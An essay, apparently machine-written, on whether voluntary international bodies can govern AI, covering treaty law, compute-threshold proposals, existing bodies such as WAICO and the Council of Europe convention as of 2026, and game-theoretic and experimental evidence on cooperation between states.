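# The feasibility of voluntary international institutions for governing AI

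## What a voluntary global AI authority would be

A global AI authority is an international body with some power over how companies and governments develop or use AI. It could be a treaty organisation with its own inspectors, or just a standing committee that collects reports. It is voluntary if it binds only states that have agreed to it.

Much of the current interest in a global AI authority dates to spring 2023, according to Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). That spring, three cofounders of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, proposed a body for very powerful AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, and others made their own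 proposals. In *International AI Institutions*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new bodies.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the usual reasons for governing AI internationally. The supply chain for AI chips runs through several countries, so no government can check compliance alone. Harm from AI can cross borders, and states competing with each other may neglect safety. But the same rivalry gives governments a motive to stay out of an international authority. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models (frontier AI), would give up the most freedom of action. Whether states could still build an authority by consent, and in steps, depends partly on what consent means in law.

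### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The main rules for making one are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A conference normally adopts a text by a two-thirds vote, but that vote binds nobody. Governments then sign, which usually shows that they intend to join later. Signing obliges a government only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and this duty ends if the government makes clear that it will not join. The United States and Israel both gave such notice after signing the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

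A state normally binds itself to a treaty by ratifying it, which means depositing its formal consent with the treaty's keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead, with the same legal effect.

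A treaty that states have ratified may not bind them yet, because it must first enter into force. If the text does not set a rule for this, every negotiating state has to consent. No treaty deposited with the UN Secretary-General has ever used that default, because universal participation is too hard to get, so drafters write an entry-into-force rule instead. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two states to join, and the treaty creating the International Criminal Court needed sixty. Some rules also specify which states must join. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs all of 44 listed states to ratify it, and it has still not entered into force. If an AI treaty required ratification by both the United States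 and China, no other member would be bound unless those two were, but either government could block the treaty by not ratifying it.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, but it does not bind non-parties. If the treaty has an exit clause, that clause governs withdrawal. If it has none, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

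Much international cooperation relies not on treaties but on soft law, meaning declarations, codes and standards that states accept without a legal duty to obey them. States can agree on soft law more quickly, but they can also ignore it more easily. Maas and Villalobos see American policy moving away from treaties and towards these nonbinding agreements, which could be an obstacle for any plan that needs American ratification.

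### Consent is not the same as freedom from pressure

Nearly all international institutions are voluntary in the legal sense. This is because international law has almost no coercive enforcement, so states may ignore rules they never accepted, and because states tend to see such rules as illegitimate (Guzman 2012, *Against Consent*). Guzman treats the exceptions, which include customary law and some powers of the UN Security Council, as marginal.

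Guzman also thinks the drawbacks of requiring consent are too great. If every state can refuse, only changes that benefit every affected state get through, and negotiators often win the last signatures by weakening the text. In his example, international law lets an upstream state pollute a river until it agrees otherwise, so the downstream state has to bribe, cajole or shame it, and bargains from weakness. A country without frontier AI companies is in much the same position as the downstream state. Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* calls the result a "participation deficit", meaning that consent cannot ensure that every state a problem affects will join the treaty meant to solve it. Guzman proposes giving more weight to soft law that international organisations and tribunals produce without each state's agreement. That goes beyond a strictly voluntary authority, but perhaps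 not far, since each state still decides whether to follow soft law.

A state's consent can also be legally valid but reluctant. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, or by threatening the other side's negotiator, but its article on coercing a state mentions only force, not economic pressure. Developing countries, for instance, accepted the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property because membership required it. Guzman writes that most would have preferred to live without the rules, and that compliance has been a major issue since. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2004) argues more generally that some powerful states can remove the status quo as an option, so that others must choose between joining an institution and something worse than what they had before. An AI agreement whose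 members refused to sell advanced chips to outsiders would work the same way. It would be legally voluntary, but a small country might feel it had no choice.

### Four levels of authority

"Authority" can describe an institution with very little power or a great deal, and a proposal that looks easy at one level of power may be infeasible at another.

| Level | What the body may do | An example for AI |
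|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talk and share information | Members send reports of AI accidents and misuse to a common database |
| 2 | Assess and report | Experts test a new model and publish the results |
| 3 | Set rules and inspect | Inspectors visit data centres to check that operators follow agreed rules |
| 4 | Restrict and enforce | The body caps the size of training runs and acts against violations |

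The incident database comes from a 2023 proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, and members would need to provide little beyond information. Testing requires more, since the testers need access to the model. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, though the British institute has warned that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. A bad result would embarrass a company, but a body at this level could not order the company to do anything.

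Inspection raises the problem of verification, or how parties check that others keep an agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) arranges the options by how intrusive they are. States can report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. An outside body can check whether national regulators do their job, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Or inspectors can look for large data centres and enter them, an approach partly modelled on the IAEA's. More intrusive methods are harder to agree on, partly because governments fear that inspectors will pass secrets to rivals.

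A cap on training is the most demanding of the four examples. Regulators would forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform. Under treaty law, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own obligations. A secret training run by a leading state would probably qualify. But the prospect of other members abandoning the cap is a poor deterrent unless the members have also agreed on other penalties.

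Incremental adoption means growing in steps, by adding members, powers, or both. Adding members is legally simple because a new member accedes to an existing treaty. Adding powers is harder because, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Under that default, the other members cannot vote to impose inspections on a state that joined to share incident reports.

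Drafters have designed treaties to expand over time in several ways. A framework convention sets broad duties first and leaves detail to later protocols, as the UN climate convention did. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons requires each state to accept at least two of its protocols and lets it add more at any time. Under the Convention against Torture, a committee may hear individuals' complaints only against states that have separately accepted this power. The IAEA began with a statute that a UN conference approved in 1956 and took on a wider mandate under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. However, Ho and colleagues expect a club of like-minded countries to make decisions more easily but then have more trouble enlisting other countries.

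### One body, one treaty or many bodies

Ho and colleagues' paper, an early survey of possible designs, sorts the functions an international body could perform into four models. It was written when Britain's taskforce on advanced models was still a proposal.

A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced systems, much as Gavi does with vaccines, and could offer that access as a reward for accepting rules. An AI Safety Project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, would gather researchers and computing power for safety research.

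The four models have different weaknesses. A body modeled on the IPCC would have less research to draw on, since a recent IPCC assessment used 14,000 scientific papers and research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. The Collaborative might spread dangerous technology along with useful technology, and the Safety Project might pull researchers away from the companies where their work matters most. The Governance Organization is the only one of the four that clearly involves rules and inspections. It also faces the problems that matter most for feasibility, which are how to induce states to take part and how to write standards as fast as the technology changes.

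Later authors drafted treaties, which Scholefield and colleagues review. Most of the drafts would regulate any model whose training exceeds a compute threshold, because compute is physical and countable, and a few companies supply most of it. The proposed thresholds vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. EU law uses 10²⁵ too, as the level above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Some drafts set more than one threshold. Tolga Bilge's would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models with more than 10²³ operations, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

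Any compute threshold becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so developers could soon build an equally capable model with less compute than the threshold. Most drafts therefore provide for regular revision.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models above it during development. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, the governments concerned would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would restrict development without a strong central body, which may make it easier to accept, but it would depend heavily on trust. Security rules may let an institute examine in depth only the models that companies build in its own country, so the United States and China would each have to accept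 the other's verdict on models built there. An international inspectorate, which Scholefield and colleagues also suggest, could reduce that suspicion, but it would bring back the difficulty of agreeing on inspections.

Klein and Patrick doubt that any single institution will be enough. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different members and tasks and no one in overall charge. They argue that AI needs progress on several fronts at once, and that separate bodies let membership vary with the subject, from the whole UN to a few capable states. Work can also start without treaties, which they think will be impossible to agree on for many AI issues in the short and medium term. They acknowledge that no one fills the gaps or removes the duplication, and that a dissatisfied state can turn to a friendlier forum or found a rival one. Climate policy and cyberspace are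 both governed this way, and they treat cyberspace as a warning.

This argument is persuasive for information sharing and testing, where two bodies with different members can both do useful work. It is much less persuasive for a cap on training. If one leading AI state stays outside, the others have to decide whether to limit their own training while it continues, however many organisations they have joined.

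### Three tests of feasibility

A plan for a voluntary authority is feasible only if it can pass three tests together.

**Would the states that matter join?** Which states matter depends on what power the authority would have. An incident database is useful even if many countries don't join. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would need both the United States and China, and a chip-tracking scheme would also need the few countries that make chips.

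Evidence that a voluntary AI authority had enough power to change behaviour would be a company or government doing something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a model or opening a data centre to inspectors. A long list of signatories is poor evidence of success because a weak text attracts members easily.

A global AI authority might not arrive in time. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took less than two years, from 1987 to the start of 1989, even though it required ratification by states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI authority may need to be set up faster than either treaty took effect. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think regulators may need to revise compute thresholds as often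 as every couple of months.

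## Taking stock of what states have joined so far

By the end of 2026, a government could belong to a UN dialogue on AI, a new organisation in Shanghai, a European human rights treaty or a network of testing institutes, and could also have signed several summit declarations. Beyond the number of signatures, an audit of these arrangements covers which states have joined, which are missing, what members must do, what each body may do, and how a member leaves.

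### How to audit an institution

A signature alone does not usually bind a state, so the useful figures are how many states have ratified a treaty and how many must ratify it before it enters into force.

The absence of the Netherlands or Taiwan would leave a large gap in a scheme to track advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty, since most governments do not recognise it as a state.

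What members must do depends on an agreement's wording and its exceptions. "Shall" normally creates a duty, while "should" or "where appropriate" leaves the decision to the member. But even a duty may not cover important AI systems if the text exempts national security or research.

A treaty can impose real duties on its members while giving its central body no role beyond reading their reports. If the body can test or inspect, the most important questions are whether the state or company must agree each time and what happens if it refuses.

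Exit clauses matter because a member that can leave on three months' notice can escape almost any restriction soon after it becomes burdensome. A long notice period constrains members more, but only slightly if nobody penalises a state that ignores it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most ambitious existing body in form, since China designed it as a standing organisation with its own treaty and headquarters. The Chinese government proposed it in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he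 called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO's founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Brazil, and Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Egypt and Qatar. Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Togo and Sudan among them. By 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, which is quick growth for a body less than four months old. But Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent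 official representatives to the conference that launched WAICO, so many of the governments that attended left without signing.

Chinese announcements call all 38 countries founding members, but most of them had probably only signed. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, and three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify (Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Russia's government then issued a decree accepting the agreement, which Kazakov (2026) reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The decree requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China, not the UN, keeps the treaty.

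The United States is the most important country that has not joined. It has its own grouping, the AI Opportunity Partnership, and Kazakhstan is the only country in both, according to a Reuters report cited in The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (2026).

WAICO members' duties appear to be light. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Kazakhstan published a draft of the agreement before signing. Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reports that the draft described a platform for cooperation on governance, standards and safe development,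 for civilian purposes only. The Kazakh ministry responsible expected no negative social, economic or legal consequences from joining, which suggests that the agreement does not let foreign inspectors into the country's data centres.

**What the body may do.** None of these accounts mentions a power to test models, inspect facilities or penalise anyone, which puts WAICO at level 1. At the launch, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, urged members to develop common standards for testing and certifying AI systems. If WAICO ran those tests itself, it would reach level 2. In November, China's spokesman instead emphasised getting the organisation running, and practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.

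**How members vote, pay and leave.** The official announcements describe WAICO's aims but not its rules on voting, funding, entry into force or withdrawal. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, described the leadership and governance as still unfinished after the first 37 signatures. These rules will determine how much control China has over WAICO. With one vote per country, the smaller members could outvote China. Under consensus, any member, including China, could block a decision. If China pays most of the budget, it may control decisions whatever the voting rule. If the agreement has no exit clause, treaty law's default rules on withdrawal apply.

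China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states, and describes AI governance as splitting into a Chinese path built around WAICO and an American path built around export controls. Kazakhstan partly contradicts this two-path account. It joined Pax Silica, an American-backed framework on chips, minerals and energy, three weeks before it signed in Shanghai. On the day it signed, it also announced more than 70 documents with China, with a headline value of over $15 billion. So at level 1 a country can still accept offers from both sides. The deals also make it hard to tell how much a signature reflects interest in governing AI rather than in doing business with China. But if Kazakhstan really is the only country in both groups, the two-path account describes the other countries fairly well.

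### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created, without a vote, two AI bodies that place no duties on governments: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Any UN member may take part in the Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments exchange views there but cannot bind one another, and any government can stop attending.

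The panel is a modest level 2 body. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report on the evidence about AI's risks and opportunities. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The experts can review published research, but they have no right to examine a company's unreleased models. The mandate also excludes military AI.

The United States let the founding resolution pass but voted against appointing the panel's forty experts in February 2026. The Assembly appointed them anyway, by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US government rejects a governing role for the UN in AI, though the panel includes American scientists. A majority of states can therefore set up an assessment body over American opposition, but they cannot make American companies open their models to it. Without that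 access, the panel will know less about frontier AI than the companies do.

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The panel's history suggests that this is optimistic. World leaders called for a panel in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The Assembly then took eleven months to agree on the terms and almost six more to appoint the members, even though the panel has no power over anyone. Governments could plausibly agree on a declaration of principles within a year, but a ratified treaty with inspectors is implausible in that time unless something changes their minds.

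### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty with binding duties on AI. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may also join. The preamble, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is written on behalf of the member states "and the other signatories". The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. China has not signed. Georgia has signed both this convention and the WAICO agreement.

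Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, that people can complain about decisions that seriously affect them, and that someone assesses the risks. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that they judge incompatible with human rights. The exceptions then take a good deal back:

- Public authorities, and companies acting for them, have to follow the convention's principles. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying those principles and taking "other appropriate measures".
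- National defence falls outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.
- Research and development on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt.

The third exception matters most for frontier AI, because plans to govern the most capable models usually focus on training, before release, and the convention mostly exempts that stage.

The central body is a conference of the parties, which meets to discuss how the convention is working. Each party reports to it within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference cannot fine a state or inspect a laboratory, and parties settle disputes by negotiation. The convention has binding rules but no inspections, so it fits level 2 better than level 3. A party can leave on about three months' notice.

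The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. This threshold is low, but the convention was still not in force a year after it opened for signature. The European Commission, which proposes EU law, did not ask the EU's member governments to conclude the convention on the EU's behalf until June 2025, in its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The United States signed under President Biden, but a signature without ratification does not change American companies' legal obligations.

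### The network of testing institutes

Some governments have set up national institutes to test advanced AI models, and in November 2024 ten of these formed an international network. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. Members share methods and run joint tests. There is no treaty, and any member can leave by no longer taking part.

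For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to find out why different laboratories get different results from what looks like the same test. Any stronger authority would need this work, because a state will not accept a rival's verdict on a model if the two cannot agree on how to measure it.

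Choosing an open model also avoided the hard problem of access. Testing a closed model before release requires the company's cooperation or a national law, and the network has no power to secure either. The network belongs at level 2 and has continued through political change, though its members evidently found it easier to keep cooperating on measurement than to keep agreeing on its purpose. The American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the network later replaced the word in its own name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

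### Summit declarations and the Paris Call

The summit declarations are not legally binding, and their signatories have varied. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement that referred to identifying thresholds for severe risk. China signed neither. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty signatories, including China, backed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. In Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration.

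The list of signatories roughly doubled or tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, but the text shifted from danger to growth, access and voluntary sharing of tools. The return of the United States is therefore weak evidence of renewed interest in governing AI, because it had less to object to. Bletchley arguably did more with fewer countries, because its participants backed an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which has since appeared in two full editions.

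The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is narrower. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Including companies is useful because they hold the information that an alert would contain. But each signatory decides for itself when testing is appropriate, and nobody checks those decisions.

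### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, with talks planned for November. The two countries had already made a little progress. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

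A channel of this kind is a level 1 arrangement that either government can leave without notice, but it includes both the United States and China, which the other bodies do not bring together under any duty. It could be valuable in the hours after an AI system caused damage across a border, when neither government knew whether the other had intended it. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The record of Chinese-American hotlines is less encouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers and Beijing declined.

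### Breadth against duties

| Body | Who is in | Who is missing | What members must do | What the body may do | How a member leaves | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | No state formally | Nothing | Host discussions | Stops attending | 1 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | US government opposed the appointments | Nothing | Publish assessments | Not applicable | 2 |
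| Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries | Neither leading AI state | Nothing binding | No body | Disregards it | 1 |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | United States | Cooperate on standards and capacity | Run a forum, harmonise standards | Not given in the announcements | 1 |
| Council of Europe convention | US, EU, Britain, Japan and others have signed | China | Protect human rights, with wide exceptions | Review members' reports | About three months' notice | 2 |
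| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU at launch | China | Nothing binding | Coordinate joint tests | Stops taking part | 2 |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | US, China, Google, Meta | Test "where appropriate", share alerts | No body | Disregards it | 1 |
| US–China channel | Two countries | Everyone else | Talk, report incidents | No body | Stops answering | 1 |

Nothing in the table reaches level 3. The broadest arrangements impose no duties on their members, and the one treaty with detailed duties has far fewer signatories than the Delhi declaration. This trade-off between broad membership and strong duties is to be expected when every state can refuse, but it does not always hold. The Paris Call has few members and weak duties, so keeping a group small removes some of the governments that might have objected but does not by itself make the promises stronger.

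The same trade-off appears within the convention itself. Its drafters wanted binding rules but also wanted the United States to join, so they let each party decide how to treat private companies. As a result, the rules are loosest for the companies that build frontier AI.

The more serious gap is that no arrangement that legally binds its members or tests models includes both the United States and China. Both belong to the UN and endorsed the Delhi text, and they have agreed to talk to each other. Either WAICO or the Council of Europe could add another fifty countries without closing this gap.

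Eight arrangements are a small sample. Most are under three years old, and none has had much time to grow. Whether they can grow depends partly on their rules for amendment. An amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so each new party that joins under today's mild terms can block stricter ones. A separate protocol that binds only the parties that choose to join it would avoid this problem.

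## Testing whether a state gains by joining

A government deciding whether to join an AI agreement has to compare how it would fare inside and outside, and both depend on what other governments do. Existing arrangements require so little that their membership lists are poor evidence of which states would join a stricter one. A state that endorsed the Delhi declaration, for example, may still refuse to cap its companies' training runs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a rough way to predict, before anyone drafts a treaty, whether a state would gain by joining.

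### Which problem the agreement has to solve

Suppose two states each choose between restraint, such as forgoing very large training runs, and carrying on. A state's payoff is R if both show restraint, P if both carry on, T if it carries on while the other shows restraint, and S if it alone shows restraint. The ranking of these payoffs determines which problem the states face. In a standards problem, the states instead choose between two rules.

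| Problem | Payoff condition | An AI function that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S. Carrying on pays more whatever the other state does, yet both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race | A cap on training, if governments prize a lead and think the danger small |
| Assurance game, or stag hunt | R > T, P > S and R > P. Each state restrains if it is sure of the other, and otherwise carries on | Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions |
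| Standards problem | Sharing either rule pays more than using different ones | A common format for incident reports |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise achieves little because even a state that fully trusts its rival gains by cheating. The agreement has to change the payoffs through penalties or rewards.

An assurance game has two equilibria: either both states restrain themselves or neither does, and in both cases no state gains by changing course alone. The choice of whether to automate nuclear launches plausibly fits this model. A government gains little by letting software launch its missiles while its rival keeps people in charge, and it runs a higher risk of accidental war. It might still automate if it suspected that the rival had done so and could strike faster. If so, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control needs no penalties, but each side needs some way to see that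 the other is keeping to it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standards problem with two friends who prefer different coffee shops, but would each rather be together than alone at their favourite. States may argue hard over which rule to adopt, but once they share one, no state gains by leaving it. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships worked this way. It cut oil releases from tankers through technology standards that became more valuable to each country as more countries adopted them.

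A negotiator can usually tell the problems apart by asking what a government would do if it were certain the others would comply, and what it would do if it were certain they would not. One treaty may contain several of these problems. Agreeing on a format for incident reports is a standards problem, but filing a report that embarrasses a country's own leading company is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Much of what WAICO and the network of testing institutes do is standards work, so their growth is weak evidence that states would accept a cap.

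### Why a treaty against free riding stays small

With more than two states, a prisoner's dilemma creates free riders, states that benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. No outside power can enforce a treaty between states, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett built an influential model to ask which treaties would enforce themselves. In such a treaty, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

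In a hypothetical group of ten equal states, each state that exercises restraint loses 5 units of benefit but gives every state, including itself, 2 units. If all ten exercise restraint, each gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. A state that exercises restraint alone has a net loss of 3, so without a treaty no state does so and all get zero.

Some of the states could form a treaty whose members restrain themselves only if that leaves them better off. Two members would net −1 each, so they would not restrain themselves. Three would net 1 each, while the seven outsiders would get 6 each. The three-member treaty is stable because no state gains by leaving or joining. If a member left, the other two would stop restraining themselves, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 6 to 3.

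A treaty of four is unstable. Each member nets 3 but could get 6 by leaving while the other three continue. Every larger treaty also gives its members an incentive to leave. Even a state that leaves a treaty of all ten raises its net gain from 15 to 18. The ten states therefore end up with a combined 45 out of a possible 150.

Raising the benefits of restraint, as a more urgent problem would, does not by itself produce a broad treaty. If each state's restraint gave everyone 3 instead of 2, two states would be enough to make a treaty worthwhile, so the stable treaty would shrink to two members. The combined payoff would be 50 out of a possible 250.

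Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties can achieve little when many countries are involved. Eichner and Pethig write in *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade* that stable treaties have at most three signatories in the basic version of the model.

One objection is that states deal with each other repeatedly, so the ten could agree to abandon restraint for good if anyone is caught cheating. A cheat would gain 3 for a year and, once caught, lose 15 in every later year. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an exact condition for such threats to work. If governments value next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, the threat would keep all ten states in the treaty even if inspectors had only about a 2 per cent chance of catching a cheat each year.

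The threat is not credible, because after one state has cheated, the other nine still net 13 each by continuing and would get zero by carrying out the punishment. Barrett's paper includes a second model, with repeated play, that allows only punishments the states would not want to renegotiate afterwards. Its conclusion is as pessimistic as the first model's.

Stable treaties can be larger under other assumptions. Eichner and Pethig add international trade in fuel and goods, and find that stable treaties may be much larger. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg model unequal countries, use a different test of stability, and also find much larger coalitions. The Montreal Protocol, which almost every country has joined, restricted trade with outsiders. This made trade with members a club benefit, which changed the payoffs of joining.

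The three-member limit is therefore a concern for treaties that offer members nothing exclusive, but it need not hold for others. It may also matter less for AI than for climate, because frontier training is concentrated in two states. A three-member treaty could cover most of that training if it included both.

### Experiments on avoiding a shared disaster

In Barrett's model, each extra bit of restraint does some good. With some dangers, though, restraint does no good until it reaches a threshold. Economists and biologists have tested how people behave in that situation.

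Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put 180 students into groups of six. Each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group collected at least €120, an average of €20 per student, its members kept the rest of their money. If it collected less, they all lost the rest with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment.

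Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent. Failing made sense at 10 per cent, because a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 for one who paid a fair share. At 90 per cent, a student who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep only €4, yet half the groups failed. The students could see one another's payments but could not talk.

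Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments that differed in what the students knew. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. Before contributing, students announced a proposed target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither of which was binding.

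In the simplest treatment, every member lost €15 unless the group's contributions reached a threshold of 150 chips. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, which made no significant difference. Groups avoided the loss in 18 of the 20 games with a known threshold. In the other two treatments, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and cooperation collapsed. The loss was certain in 16 of 20 games and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four.

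The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold was known to be 150 and the nine others contributed 15 chips each, a student ended with €12.50 by also contributing 15 and €2.75 by contributing nothing, so honouring the pledge was better. Uncertainty about the threshold turned this assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Each chip above 100 then cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Counting the €0.05 return, that was worth about €0.20 to the student who bought the chip and €2 to the whole group, but the chip cost €1.

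Groups facing an uncertain threshold also proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but contributed fewer than 80. About four in five students in these groups gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged.

This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it, or how much compute that would take. Drafters chose the compute thresholds in the draft treaties without this knowledge. A government that doubts whether danger begins exactly at a threshold has a reason to exceed it slightly. It may also endorse an ambitious target that it does not intend to meet, so enthusiasm at a summit is weak evidence of later compliance.

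Student experiments are a good way to test whether changing one feature of a game, such as knowledge of the threshold, changes what people do, but they are a poor guide to how likely governments are to cooperate. A student decides alone, within minutes, with a few euros at stake. A government answers to a legislature and to powerful companies, but it can also send inspectors and will still be dealing with the same rivals in ten years. Some of these differences make cooperation easier and some make it harder, so it is not clear whether governments would cooperate more or less than students do.

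The students also all accepted that the disaster was real, since it was in the instructions, whereas governments disagree about whether the danger from AI is real.

Still, at least one real case fits the same pattern. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments recognised a limit of 2°C of warming and then, as Barrett and Dannenberg note, pledged too little to meet it. Richer communication might help somewhat. In the experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when members could express their mood and expectations, even when the members came from different cultures, but determined free riders did not change their behaviour.

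### Does AI meet every condition for failure?

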